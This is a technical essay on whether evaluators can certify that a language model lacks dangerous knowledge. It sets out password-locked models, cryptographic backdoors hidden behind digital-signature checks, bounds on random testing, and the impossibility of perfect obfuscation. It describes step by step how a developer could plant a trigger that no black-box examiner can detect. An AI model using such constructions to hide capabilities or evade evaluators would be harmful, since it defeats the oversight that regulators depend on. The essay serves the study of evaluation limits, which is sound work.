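# Undetectable backdoors, program obfuscation and the limits of certifying that a model lacks some knowledge

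## What does it mean to say that a model lacks some knowledge?

Developers sometimes claim that an AI model does not know a particular thing. A company might filter texts on dangerous viruses out of its language model's training data, or try to remove that knowledge after training (called unlearning), and then tell a regulator that the model cannot help anyone make such a virus. The regulator has to decide what would count as a check on that claim. Testers can question the model and may get to inspect its internals, but failing to find the knowledge does not by itself show that it is missing. Two areas of cryptography bear on how far such checks can go. One concerns backdoors, planted changes that make a model behave differently on inputs prepared with a secret. The other concerns program obfuscation, the rewriting of a program so that it still does its job while its code reveals as little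 as possible.

Both theories treat a model as a program. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models, turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The layout of the steps is short to describe, and models with the same layout differ only in their weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, therefore refer to a network's weights as its code. Their paper also includes a proof that for any Boolean circuit, an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates like those on a chip, some neural network computes the same function. Circuits can check passwords and decrypt messages, so a network with suitable weights can too. Ordinary training might never arrive at those weights, but a developer can choose them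 deliberately.

Nobody writes a model's weights line by line, as people write ordinary code, and the weights don't store facts as sentences that an inspector could look up. Anyone who says that a model lacks some knowledge therefore needs to say what it would mean for the model to have it.

### Knowledge as what someone can get out

Cryptographers met this difficulty when they wanted to say that one party in an exchange of messages "knows" a secret it never states. In *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, Bellare and Goldreich (1992) build on an earlier idea that a machine knows something if an efficient algorithm, called a knowledge extractor, can output that thing by querying the machine. In their example, a machine knows a solution to a logical formula with many true-or-false variables if some extractor, given the formula and able to query the machine, can write down a solution.

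One working extractor is enough to show that knowledge is present. A claim of absence is harder to pin down, because it says that every extractor fails, and "every" needs a range. So let an extractor be a procedure, with stated access, computing budget and side information, that tries to get a piece of knowledge out of a model. Extractor-relative absence is then the claim that no extractor in a stated class gets the knowledge out with more than a stated success rate. In symbols, a model M lacks the knowledge k relative to a class C of extractors, at level ε, if

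Pr[E, working on M, outputs k] ≤ ε for every extractor E in C.

Research on language models has independently reached much the same idea. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (2026) defines a model's implicit knowledge as the set of questions that an algorithm can answer, within a fixed computing budget, given access to the model's probabilities. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, is roughly what the model answers when asked, and it can shrink when further training teaches the model to refuse. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) describes a program that questions a model about a topic and collects the separate facts in its replies. The program stops after at most fifteen turns, or earlier if, for instance, a turn adds less than 1 percent to the collection. The paper calls the resulting frontier "pipeline-dependent" rather than an intrinsic property of the model. The same is true of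 any test of this sort, even one with a much larger budget.

A definite claim that a model lacks some knowledge must specify five things. The first is the examiner's access to the model. With black-box access, the examiner can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the examiner receives the full model, including every weight. There are levels in between, such as permission to train the model a little further. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the level of access matters. The researchers trained language models to perform well on a task when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password. On tasks that call for long answers, further training on a single good example was often enough to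 recover most of it. Someone who could only write prompts would have concluded that the same model lacked the ability.

The computing budget covers processing time and the number of queries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a common test of whether a model has memorised a text, which gives the model the opening and checks whether it produces the rest in one query with the randomness switched off. Real users can ask many times with the randomness on. If the model produces the rest of the text in one random sample in a hundred, but not with the randomness off, the test will miss it, yet a user who asks 500 times will see it with a probability of more than 99 percent.

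Side information is whatever the extractor has before it starts. In the memorisation test it is the opening of the text; elsewhere it may be a textbook or a password. Some side information would be enough without the model, and a sensible definition excludes it. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if it shows the capability on some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply what is under test. If the task is to translate French words, a request to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary is not. They add that this definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since an untried prompt might bring it out.

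The success threshold ε depends on the kind of knowledge. If a person can check an answer on the spot, such as the combination of a safe, a model that is right one time in a thousand is nearly as useful as one that is always right. The same success rate is useless for a drug dose if the person cannot tell which answers are right.

The last quantity is the baseline, the success of someone who does not have the model. Anyone can answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time. Bellare and Goldreich make room for this with what they call the knowledge error: in some protocols a party that knows nothing can still convince the other side with probability one half, and only success above that level is evidence of knowledge. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the baseline into a measure of information:

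I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here Y is the answer somebody wants, X is what they can see, and V is the set of prediction methods they can use. H_V(Y) is the average surprise of the best method in V that does not use X, where surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the method gave to the true answer. H_V(Y | X) is the average surprise of the best method in V that does use X. Suppose four answers are equally likely. Without the model, the surprise is 2 bits. If the model's output lets a person raise the probability of the true answer to one half, the surprise falls to 1 bit, so the model has supplied 1 bit of usable information.

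The measure depends on who is looking; *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls it "observer-relative". Xu and colleagues illustrate this with intercepted messages in an enemy's cipher. In classical information theory, which puts no limit on computing power, the messages reveal a great deal about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot decrypt them learns almost nothing. A larger set of methods lowers both terms of the formula, so the difference between them can go up or down. A virologist may gain nothing from a model because she could already answer the question, while a novice gains a lot. A finding that a model adds nothing for experts therefore does not carry over to beginners, even though the experts are the more capable extractors. The best raw success rate, by contrast, never falls when the class of extractors grows.

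Research on unlearning usually applies a different standard. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of ways to verify unlearning, that exact unlearning should leave a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the deleted data. This standard concerns the model's history. A model may be able to work out the contents of a paper it never saw from other papers, or retain nothing extractable from a paper it did see. The history matters to a person who wants their photographs deleted, while a regulator worried about misuse has more reason to care about what can be extracted.

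### Some vocabulary from cryptography

Cryptographers have standard ways to fix the budget and the threshold. They call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. Checking one guess at a password of n bits (zeros and ones) takes about n steps, which is efficient. Finding the password by trial and error takes up to 2ⁿ guesses, which is not efficient. When n goes from 128 to 256, checking a guess takes twice as long, while the maximum number of guesses grows by a factor of about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

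A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. MIT's *Computational secrecy* lecture notes give 2⁻ⁿ as an example and 1/n² as a counterexample. The threshold is set there because an efficient procedure can be repeated. If it succeeds with probability 1/n², running it n² times is still efficient and produces about one success on average. If it succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, the chance of any success remains negligible after any efficient number of repetitions.

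Both definitions describe what happens as n grows without limit, but a regulator has one model of a fixed size. Course notes from Brown University also give a concrete version, in which a scheme is secure at level (t, ε) if every attacker who runs for time t succeeds with probability at most ε. That is the better template for claiming that a model lacks some knowledge, because it puts numbers on the attacker's running time and chance of success.

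A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. For example, multiplying 101 by 113 to get 11,413 is quick, but finding the two factors from 11,413 takes some trial and error. For well-chosen primes of many hundreds of digits, nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Most of cryptography, and most of the theory of hidden behaviour in models, depends on the assumption that one-way functions exist.

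Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if no efficient test tells them apart with more than a negligible advantage, where the advantage is the difference between how often the test outputs "yes" on one source and on the other. For example, one source could be 256 fair coin flips and the other 256 bits that a pseudorandom generator stretches out of 128 random bits. The generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a tester with unlimited time could list all its outputs and almost never be wrong about which source a string came from. If the generator is sound, an efficient tester does hardly better than guessing.

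### A model with a password

Suppose a model behaves like any other, except that it answers one dangerous question if the prompt contains a 128-bit password that its developer chose at random. Without the password, the model responds "I don't know" to that question, and nobody could work out the answer without the model.

An examiner with black-box access and no password can only guess. There are 2¹²⁸ possible passwords, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a trillion different guesses have about a 3 in 10²⁷ chance of including the right one. At a trillion guesses per second, the examiner would need, on average, several hundred million times the age of the universe to find it. The developer, who has the password, can always get the answer with one query.

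So the knowledge is absent from the model relative to black-box extractors that make a trillion queries without side information, at any meaningful threshold, but present in the same weights relative to a black-box extractor that has the password and makes one query. More careful questioning would not have changed the first result, because ordinary questions do not contain the password.

Some efficient extractor succeeds on this model, because one short program has the correct password written in. There are 2¹²⁸ such programs, one for each possible password, and the examiner can't tell which one works. It is therefore false that no efficient extractor exists for this model, or for any model with a short hidden trigger. Another short program prints the dangerous answer without using the model at all, so on a literal reading the baseline is already perfect and the model adds nothing. If we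 consider only which extractors exist, the claim that the model lacks the knowledge is trivially false when we count raw success and trivially true when we count what the model adds to the baseline.

*Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) deals with the same problem in hash functions, which turn strings of any length into strings of one fixed length. Since there are more inputs than outputs, two inputs must share an output, and a tiny program exists that prints such a pair. For a good hash function, however, "us human beings might be unable to write the program down". When people call the function secure, they mean that nobody knows how to find a pair.

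There are two ways to make that precise, and both carry over to models. The more common one is to choose the extractor first and draw the secret afterwards. Any fixed black-box extractor that makes q queries then has at most a q/2¹²⁸ chance of finding the password. This is consistent with the earlier statement that for each password some program succeeds, because there the program is chosen after the password. This definition works well for the password, which was drawn at random, but less well for a single fixed fact, which was not.

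Rogaway's solution is to state theorems as explicit reductions. A reduction is a recipe that turns a solution of one problem into a solution of another. For example, a theorem of this kind gives a procedure for using a known attack on a protocol to find a pair of colliding inputs for its hash function. An older theorem would say only that if an attack on the protocol exists, then an attack on the hash function exists, which is trivially true because such an attack always exists. Explicit reductions instead connect what one person can find to what another can find. The security of a hidden trigger can rest on a reduction in the same way, if any procedure that finds the trigger would also solve a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades.

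For a claim about a model, the useful class contains the extractors that a stated examiner could find and run. This class can change overnight even if the weights stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a dishonest company, Snoogle, that trains a loan-approval model for a bank and keeps a backdoor key, the secret needed to prepare inputs that activate the backdoor. Snoogle then sells a service that tells applicants which few digits of their application to change, and how, so that the model approves the loan. Each customer gains a working procedure that no examiner at the bank could have found. If the key leaked, everybody would gain one at once.

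### What there is to hide

An examiner who can only ask the model questions cannot find the password that triggers the answer, read the answer, or tell the model from one that lacks the answer. An examiner with white-box access may be able to do some of these things but not others.

If the weights contain the password in plain form, an examiner who understands the part that compares it with the prompt can read it. The weights could instead contain only the output of a one-way function applied to the password, which is enough to check a guess. Well-designed login systems store passwords in much this way. The examiner then can't recover the password without reversing the function, but the dangerous answer may still be readable in the weights behind the check. Encrypting the answer, with the password as the key, hides the answer too. But the examiner can still see a check and a block of unreadable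 numbers, which shows that something is hidden there, and can reasonably refuse to approve the model.

Hiding the presence of a secret is the most demanding of these, and it implies the others. Suppose an efficient procedure, run on models with a hidden answer, found the trigger one time in a hundred. The examiner could run it on any model, try the trigger it suggests, and report a hidden answer whenever the dangerous answer comes out. Honest models would not produce that answer, because they do not have it. This test would have an advantage of about one in a hundred, which is not negligible. So if models with the hidden answer are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, no efficient procedure finds the trigger, or reads the content, more than a negligible fraction of the time. The converse is false, because no efficient procedure can find the trigger or read the content of the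 encrypted answer, yet its presence is obvious.

A backdoor is undetectable if the model containing it is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one under the stated type of access, black-box or white-box. The payload is what the model outputs when someone activates the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues study classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, where the payload is a changed label, such as approval for a loan that should be rejected. In the password example, the payload is an answer to a question. It could in principle be a whole manual, though a proof about labels does not automatically cover that case.

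### Honest, careless and bad-faith developers

How much a test shows depends on who built the model and what they wanted. An honest developer knows what went into training, reports it truthfully and searches thoroughly for information the model might reveal. An examiner can rely on that developer's records and use tests mostly to catch surprises.

A careless developer also believes what it says, but its methods did not work as it thinks. The filter let some texts through, or the unlearning taught the model to avoid a subject without removing what it had learned. Greenblatt and colleagues point to a growing body of work in which techniques meant to remove dangerous capabilities only hide them, so that a cleverly worded prompt still brings them out. Sampling works reasonably well here because nobody holds a key or has hidden the knowledge to evade the examiner's questions. If the model gives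 out the knowledge on one ordinary prompt in a thousand, an examiner who tries 3,000 such prompts has only about a 5 percent chance of missing it. The remaining danger is unusual prompts, which an outsider may find by luck or persistence.

A bad-faith developer controls training, may keep a key, and wants the model to pass a test it should fail. Greenblatt and colleagues compare such a developer to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions. Some of the methods need no cryptography. Xue and colleagues warn that a company can run several verification methods and show the regulator only the results that look good. This is easy because, as they report, the same model can pass one check for unlearning and fail another. With cryptography the developer can do much more. The argument from 3,000 prompts assumed a failure rate of one in a thousand, but a developer with a password can set it to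 one in 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even the largest feasible sample then gives the examiner almost no information about whether the model has the knowledge.

The question of what an examiner can certify about a model from a bad-faith developer is harder than the other two, and the answer depends on the examiner's access to the model. An examiner who can only query the model has to consider backdoors built from digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, while one who can read the weights has to consider what obfuscation can hide in them. Whether a certificate is true then depends on which extractors its wording covers and whether those extractors may have the developer's secret key.

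## Can questioning a model show that knowledge is absent?

The model with the 128-bit password defeats any examiner who can only ask questions, but it is a single contrived example. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a similar trick is possible with every training method. If one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can take whatever model an honest method produces and add a backdoor that no efficient examiner with black-box access can detect. The models in the paper only attach labels or scores to their inputs, so how much the result has to do with dangerous knowledge depends on the details of the proof.

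### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The definition involves three algorithms. Train is the honest method. It draws labelled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier h, which gives every input the label +1 or −1, for instance "approve the loan" or "refuse it". Backdoor is what the dishonest developer runs instead. It draws on the same data but returns two things, a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ such that

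‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The first condition requires x′ to be within distance γ of x, so the altered loan application still looks like the original. The second requires the label to flip. In a version for models that output a number between −1 and +1, the key holder also chooses which end of the range the output moves to.

So far nothing prevents an examiner from noticing. To define undetectability, let A be an efficient tester who sends inputs to a model, reads the outputs and finally answers 1 or 0. The backdoor is black-box undetectable with respect to Train if, for every such tester and every source of data, the difference

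|Pr[A answers 1 after questioning h] − Pr[A answers 1 after questioning h̃]|

is negligible in n, the security parameter, which the developer chooses and which sets the length of the key. As with the password, the definition fixes the tester before Backdoor draws the key.

Measuring accuracy on fresh examples is an efficient test, so a model with an undetectable backdoor is as accurate as an honestly trained one. A bank that checks its new loan model against past applications will find no sign of the backdoor.

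### A check that anyone can run and only one person can satisfy

Goldwasser and colleagues begin with a simple backdoor. They divide an input's numbers into n groups and choose n secret bits, one for each group. The backdoor opens if, in every group, the count of non-negative numbers is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. An input chosen without knowledge of the bits passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while someone who knows them can make any input pass by flipping the sign of at most one number per group. The bits work like a password, and their weakness is that anybody who knows the groups and obtains one altered input can recover them by checking whether each group's count is odd or even.

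Their remedy is a digital signature, which phones use to recognise genuine software updates. The maker generates a pair of keys, keeps the signing key private and puts the verification key on every phone. It uses the signing key to compute a signature for each update, and the phone checks that signature with the verification key. A thief can read the verification key off the phone, but it does not help him sign a fake update.

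A small example of RSA, one of the oldest signature methods, shows the asymmetry. The verification key is the pair (3233, 17) and the signing key is 2753. To sign the message 2790, the signer raises it to the power 2753 and keeps the remainder after division by 3233, which is 65. To check the signature, the verifier raises 65 to the power 17 and takes the remainder again, which gives back 2790. Anyone who can factor 3233 into 53 × 61 can easily work out 2753 from the public pair, so real keys use factors with hundreds of digits.

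A forger can break the toy version by starting from the signature. Raising 65 to the power 17 in the scheme's modular arithmetic gives 2790, a message for which 65 is a valid signature, and this doesn't require the signing key. The message is probably gibberish, but cryptographers still count this as a forgery, and practical schemes prevent it by scrambling the message with a hash function before signing. In the definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use, the forger holds the verification key and may request signatures on messages of its choice. The scheme is secure if every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of producing a valid message-signature pair that it was not given.

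The flaw matters for backdoors as well. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proposes a trigger made of two strings, where the second must map to the first under a function that is hard to reverse. A tester who can compute that function can make a working trigger by picking any second string and computing the first from it. Srivastava therefore has to assume that testers can't compute the function, an assumption that a secure signature scheme doesn't need. The assumption is plausible only while testers have no access to the model's insides.

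The construction itself takes one line. The developer reads each input as three parts: the bulk of it w, a single bit y, and a string σ as long as a signature. Then

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate leaves w unchanged, sets y to select the label the key holder wants, and fills σ with the signature. At most n + 1 bits change, where n is the signature's length in bits. For a 512-bit signature in a 150,000-bit input, at most about a third of 1 percent of the bits change. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same idea to image classifiers, hiding the message and its signature in the image.

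Goldwasser and colleagues use this to prove that, if one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, meaning that leaked examples of backdoored inputs do not help anyone make new ones. The theorem holds for every procedure because the developer adds the check beside a finished classifier, without needing to know how the classifier works or to have its training data. A neural network can carry out the check, since it is an ordinary computation, and four layers are enough for some signature schemes. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves an impossibility result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. That result does not apply here because the developer writes the check in directly.

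The assumption is about as weak as cryptography allows. Cryptographers had proved by 1990 that any one-way function yields a secure signature scheme. If the assumption were false, the digital signatures that protect software updates would be insecure too.

### Any tester who succeeds has forged a signature

On an input without a valid signature, h and h̃ give the same output by construction. A tester's exchanges with the two are therefore identical until it sends an input that contains a valid signature, so its advantage in telling them apart is at most the probability that it sends one.

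Suppose that somebody had a tester with an advantage of 1 percent. This recipe would turn it into a forger:

1. Take the verification key of a stranger, whose signing key is unknown.
2. Take a trained classifier h and add the signature check with the stranger's key, which gives h̃.
3. Run the tester on h̃ and answer its questions.
4. Check every question for a valid signature, and output the first one that has it.

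The recipe forges the stranger's signature at least one time in a hundred. It takes as long as the tester takes to run, plus the time to answer the tester's questions and check each question. So an efficient tester with a noticeable advantage gives an efficient forger, and if the signature scheme is secure, no such tester exists. This is an explicit reduction of the kind Rogaway asked for.

The recipe works even if the tester can read the code of h̃. The forger built h̃, so it could hand over every weight, including the verification key, and an input on which the two models differ would still be a forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues note the stronger property that even someone who can read the code cannot efficiently find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

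The reader may well find the check, however. Goldwasser and colleagues say they make no effort to hide it, and an examiner who discovers it can refuse the model, as with the encrypted answer. White-box undetectability, where the reader cannot even tell whether a backdoor is present, requires different methods.

### What one leaked example gives away

In the loan example, each customer of the dishonest company Snoogle gets an altered application that works. A backdoor is non-replicable if customers who pooled their altered applications still could not learn to alter other people's. The formal definition compares two adversaries. The first has the model h̃ and may request altered versions of as many inputs as it can efficiently handle. It must then produce two close inputs that h̃ labels differently, and the altered input must not be one it received. The second has the same task but only the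 model to work with. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every adversary of the first kind, there is one of the second kind whose chance of success is at most negligibly lower.

The comparison is necessary because many honest classifiers already misclassify some inputs after a tiny change. A definition requiring that no one can find such an input and change might be impossible for any backdoor to satisfy.

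For the signature backdoor, the argument has two cases. If the first adversary's new altered input contains a valid signature, the adversary has forged a signature beyond those it was shown. If the input doesn't contain one, the examples the adversary received were no real help, because the second adversary could have made equivalent ones by generating its own key pair, substituting its own verification key in the model, and signing as many inputs as it liked.

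A leaked prompt that contains the password lets anyone use the backdoor on any input, whereas a leaked signature works only for the input it signs. A regulator who recovers a signed input after an incident can resend it and see the backdoor respond. This shows that the model has a backdoor, and it does not contradict undetectability, whose definition gives the tester no such example. But the regulator still cannot trigger the backdoor with any other input. Kaneko treats finding one trigger and reconstructing the rule that recognises triggers as different tasks. With signatures, anyone who can read the verification key has the rule and could screen incoming inputs with it, but cannot write an input that satisfies it.

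### What a passed test is worth

Call a model clean if it came from Train and planted if it came from Backdoor. Suppose a regulator has a test, any efficient procedure of questions and scoring, that passes clean models with probability 1 − a. The number a is the rate at which honest developers fail through bad luck. Suppose also that the test's advantage in telling the two kinds apart is at most e. The advantage is the gap between the two pass rates, so

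Pr[planted model passes] ≥ Pr[clean model passes] − e = 1 − a − e.

The test thus catches planted models at most a + e of the time, which is hardly more often than it fails honest ones.

Suppose a forger who runs for t steps against some signature scheme succeeds with probability at most t/2¹²⁸, and the whole testing campaign, including the computation behind the model's replies, takes 2⁸⁰ steps, or roughly 10²⁴. By the reduction, e is then at most 2⁻⁴⁸, about 4 in 10¹⁵. If a is 5 percent, a planted model passes with probability at least 95 percent minus e. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are planted. About 855 of the clean models and about 95 of the planted ones pass, so planted models make up 10 percent of those that pass, the same share as before the test.

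Making the test stricter doesn't help, because a test that rejects half of all planted models must also reject almost half of all clean ones. Combining different tests doesn't help either, because an efficient combination is itself an efficient test and the same bound applies.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about robustness, the property that small changes to an input never flip its label. They imagine a training method that always produces robust classifiers. If no efficient tester could distinguish a backdoored classifier from these, any efficient test that certified the robust classifiers would also certify the backdoored one. That certificate would be false, because every input to the backdoored classifier would have some small change that flips its label.

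### What random prompts do establish

Random testing can still provide some evidence. Suppose an examiner draws m prompts at random from some distribution, and a fraction p of that distribution would make the model reveal the knowledge. The chance that none of the m prompts reveals it is (1 − p)^m. For 10,000 prompts, this chance is 5 percent when p ≈ ln(20)/10,000, or about 0.03 percent. A model with a higher p would have more than a 95 percent chance of revealing the knowledge at least once, so if it never does, a higher p is implausible.

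Srivastava uses the same relation to give the number of prompts needed. To have probability 1 − η of catching behaviour that occurs at rate p, ln(1/η)/p prompts are enough. For a rate of one in a thousand and 99 percent confidence, that means 4,606 prompts. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to one in a million, at 95 percent confidence, takes about three million prompts without a hit.

Even for an honest developer, 0.03 percent may be too much. A service that handles ten million prompts a day could release the knowledge 3,000 times a day and still be consistent with the examiner's clean result. The bound also holds only for the distribution that the examiner sampled. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and sold to somebody who lives where it always snows. In his notation, ε is the share of test inputs that set off the bad behaviour, δ the share of inputs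 in real use that do, and L the extra harm they cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. He proves that any estimate of the harm in use from m random tests has, for a safe model or for its unsafe twin, an average error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If one test input in a million sets it off but half the inputs in actual use do, and L is 1, the average error after 10,000 tests is still at least 12 percentage points.

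Choosing each question based on earlier answers does not help a tester against the worst kind of trigger. Srivastava considers models whose trigger inputs are a share ε of all inputs, scattered by a random rule, and shows that m questions hit one with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them. The result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it also applies to users. Whatever inputs they send, only a share ε will set off the behaviour, on average over the choice of rule. To make a trigger that testers rarely hit but chosen users can reliably set off, the developer has to give those users something the testers lack.

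The 0.03 percent bound holds for a model with a signature backdoor, but it does not cover inputs that someone prepares with the key.

### From a changed label to a dangerous answer

Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorem for backdoors that change a model's label or score. Extending it to backdoors that make a model answer a dangerous question is an inference that the paper does not make.

The undetectability proof extends to hidden knowledge when the examiner can only question the model. The reduction relies only on the fact that the backdoored model agrees with the clean one on every input without a valid signature, so it does not matter what the model does when the signature is valid. The developer can therefore replace (−1)^y with any output the model can compute efficiently, such as a paragraph, a manual or the reply of a second language model, and the proof still holds. Language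 models usually choose their words partly at random, but the proof covers this too, because the forger in the reduction can sample replies in the same way.

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) make this replacement explicitly in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. Their planted model contains a complete second model, which takes over when the trigger is present. For language models, they describe an honest model with a malicious one behind it. Their own proof concerns examiners who read the weights and depends on obfuscation. They credit the black-box result to Goldwasser and colleagues.

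Extending the backdoor to text raises two problems. A prompt has no low-order digits that can be changed unnoticed, so the paper assumes some method of hiding bits in an ordinary-looking prompt, such as a pattern of deliberate typing errors. It also leaves non-replicability open for language models, because it isn't clear which part of a prompt the key holder should sign and which part should carry the signature. Both problems arise because the altered prompt has to look innocent, which may not matter to someone who only wants the hidden answer. If the signature can appear openly at the end of the prompt, the key holder can sign everything before it, and an outsider who wrote a new working prompt would again have forged a signature.

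The inference requires that the clean model lack the knowledge and that the planted model match it on every unsigned prompt. This condition is met if the developer stores the answer apart from the weights that do the ordinary work. If the same weights do both, the hidden knowledge may affect the model's ordinary replies, for instance by making it slightly better than the clean model at related questions. If so, the two models differ on unsigned prompts and the proof no longer applies.

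If the condition holds, the knowledge is absent from the planted model relative to every efficient black-box extractor without the signing key, at any non-negligible threshold, even though the developer can retrieve it with one prompt.

The change of payload matters more when the examiner can read the weights. In the loan model, an examiner who finds the check still can't produce an application that satisfies it, and learns nothing by switching the check off, since a flipped label contains no information that the examiner lacked. A dangerous answer does contain such information, and the plain signature construction leaves it unprotected behind the check. The examiner can get the answer without a signature by editing a copy of the model so that the check always accepts, then asking the question.

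## What does the impossibility of perfect obfuscation prove?

A developer who hides a dangerous answer behind a signature check might try to thwart an examiner who can edit the weights by scrambling the whole model, so that it still runs but nobody can find the check or read what lies behind it. Programmers have long written deliberately unreadable code. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reprints a prize-winning example from 1998, a dense block of C that translates Morse code. An algorithm may still be able to decipher code that baffles a person, though. Barak and colleagues, who first presented their results in 2001, proved that no method of scrambling can keep every program unreadable to all efficient algorithms.

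### What a perfect obfuscator would do

An obfuscator O takes a program C and returns a new program O(C). Barak and colleagues require O(C) to compute the same function as C and to be at most polynomially larger. Their security condition, which they call the virtual black-box property, compares two parties. A reader A is any efficient procedure that receives the code O(C) and answers 1 or 0. A simulator S is an efficient procedure that knows the size of C and may send it inputs, but never sees any code. The property holds if for every reader A there is a simulator S such that, for every program C, the difference

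|Pr[A answers 1 given O(C)] − Pr[S answers 1 after questioning C]|

is negligible in the size of C. Any yes-or-no fact that an efficient reader can work out from the code is then one that an efficient questioner could have worked out too.

The definition covers only one-bit answers because a reader allowed longer ones could output the code itself, while a questioner usually can't write down any program that matches C. A definition that required the questioner to do so would fail for trivial reasons. One-bit answers can still reveal a secret, since a reader can ask whether the fifth letter of a hidden answer is an "e" and then ask about the sixth. By ruling out even this modest definition, Barak and colleagues also rule out the more ambitious ones.

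A perfect obfuscator would be very useful to a bad-faith developer. Let h be an honest model and h̃ the same model with a signature backdoor, padded so that both have the same size. Then

Pr[A(O(h̃)) = 1] ≈ Pr[S^h̃ = 1] ≈ Pr[S^h = 1] ≈ Pr[A(O(h)) = 1],

where S^h means the simulator questioning h. The outer steps follow from the definition, and the middle step holds because a questioner who could tell the two models apart would have forged a signature. No efficient reader of the scrambled weights could then tell whether the model had a backdoor, and the same goes for any backdoor that questioning can't detect. The developer would only need honest developers to scramble their models as well, so that the scrambling itself did not arouse suspicion.

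### Running one program on the other

The proof that no such obfuscator exists begins with two small programs. Choose two strings a and b at random, each k bits long. The program C has a single interesting input:

C(x) = b if x = a, and a string of k zeros otherwise.

This is the model with the password again, with a as the password and b as the answer it protects. The program D takes another program P as its input and tests whether P knows the pair:

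D(P) = 1 if P(a) = b, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose somebody receives code for both programs, scrambled as heavily as the obfuscator can manage. They run D on the code of C, and it outputs 1. If they had received, instead of C, a program Z that returns zeros on every input, D would have output 0 unless b happened to be all zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. One run therefore distinguishes C from Z almost perfectly, and the recipient doesn't need to understand either program. The method relies only on the scrambled programs computing the same functions as the originals, which every obfuscator must ensure.

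Now suppose someone can only query the two programs. As long as every output is zero, the outputs show only that earlier guesses failed, so the person could have chosen all the queries in advance. A query x to C equals a with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A query P to D succeeds only if P returns b on the input a, and since b is random, that also has probability 2⁻ᵏ. After q queries, the chance of having seen a nonzero output is at most q/2ᵏ, the same bound as for guessing the password.

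The two results contradict the virtual black-box property. The reader's probability of answering 1 drops from 1 to 2⁻ᵏ when Z replaces C, while any simulator's probability changes by at most q/2ᵏ, so no simulator can match the reader in both cases.

Having the code of C differs from having query access because the code is a short text that determines C's output on all 2ᵏ inputs, and D accepts exactly that kind of text. Someone with query access gets only separate replies, all zeros, and can't assemble from them a program that D would accept. If a program could be rebuilt from its replies, its code would give no advantage over queries. It would also be trivial to obfuscate, because the developer could publish the rebuilt version.

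### From two programs to one circuit

A developer hands over one model rather than two. Barak and colleagues therefore join C and D into a single program F with a selector bit at the front:

F(0, x) = C(x) and F(1, x) = D(x).

Anyone with the code of F can make one copy with the selector fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, and run the second copy on the first. Querying F is the same as querying C and D separately, so the bound for anyone limited to queries still holds. D must also stop after a fixed number of steps, in case the program under test never finishes. This construction rules out perfect obfuscators for programs that accept inputs of any length.

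The trick fails for Boolean circuits and for neural networks that sort images or loan applications, because their inputs have a fixed length. Both copies are as large as the scrambled F, so the copy used as D would have to take in a full description of a circuit its own size, and it doesn't have enough input wires.

The solution is to let D examine a circuit one gate at a time without revealing a. Barak and colleagues give D a secret encryption key and three services, and the reader uses them like this:

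1. Ask D for the k bits of a, each one encrypted.
2. Go through the circuit for C gate by gate. For each gate, send D the encrypted values on its two input wires and the type of gate. D decrypts them, applies the gate, and returns the result encrypted.
3. Send D the encrypted outputs of the last gates. If they decrypt to b, D replies with a in the clear.
4. Run C on a, and see whether the reply is something other than zeros.

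Each message to D is short, however large the circuit. With k = 128 and a circuit of a million gates, the reader sends D 1,000,129 messages. The reader never sees an intermediate value unencrypted.

A questioner can also get the encrypted bits of a and ask D to combine them. But C accepts only plain inputs, and the questioner has no list of C's gates to work through, so they cannot produce an encryption of b. Barak and colleagues prove that a suitable encryption scheme hides the value of a even from someone who can use the gate service freely, and such schemes exist if one-way functions do.

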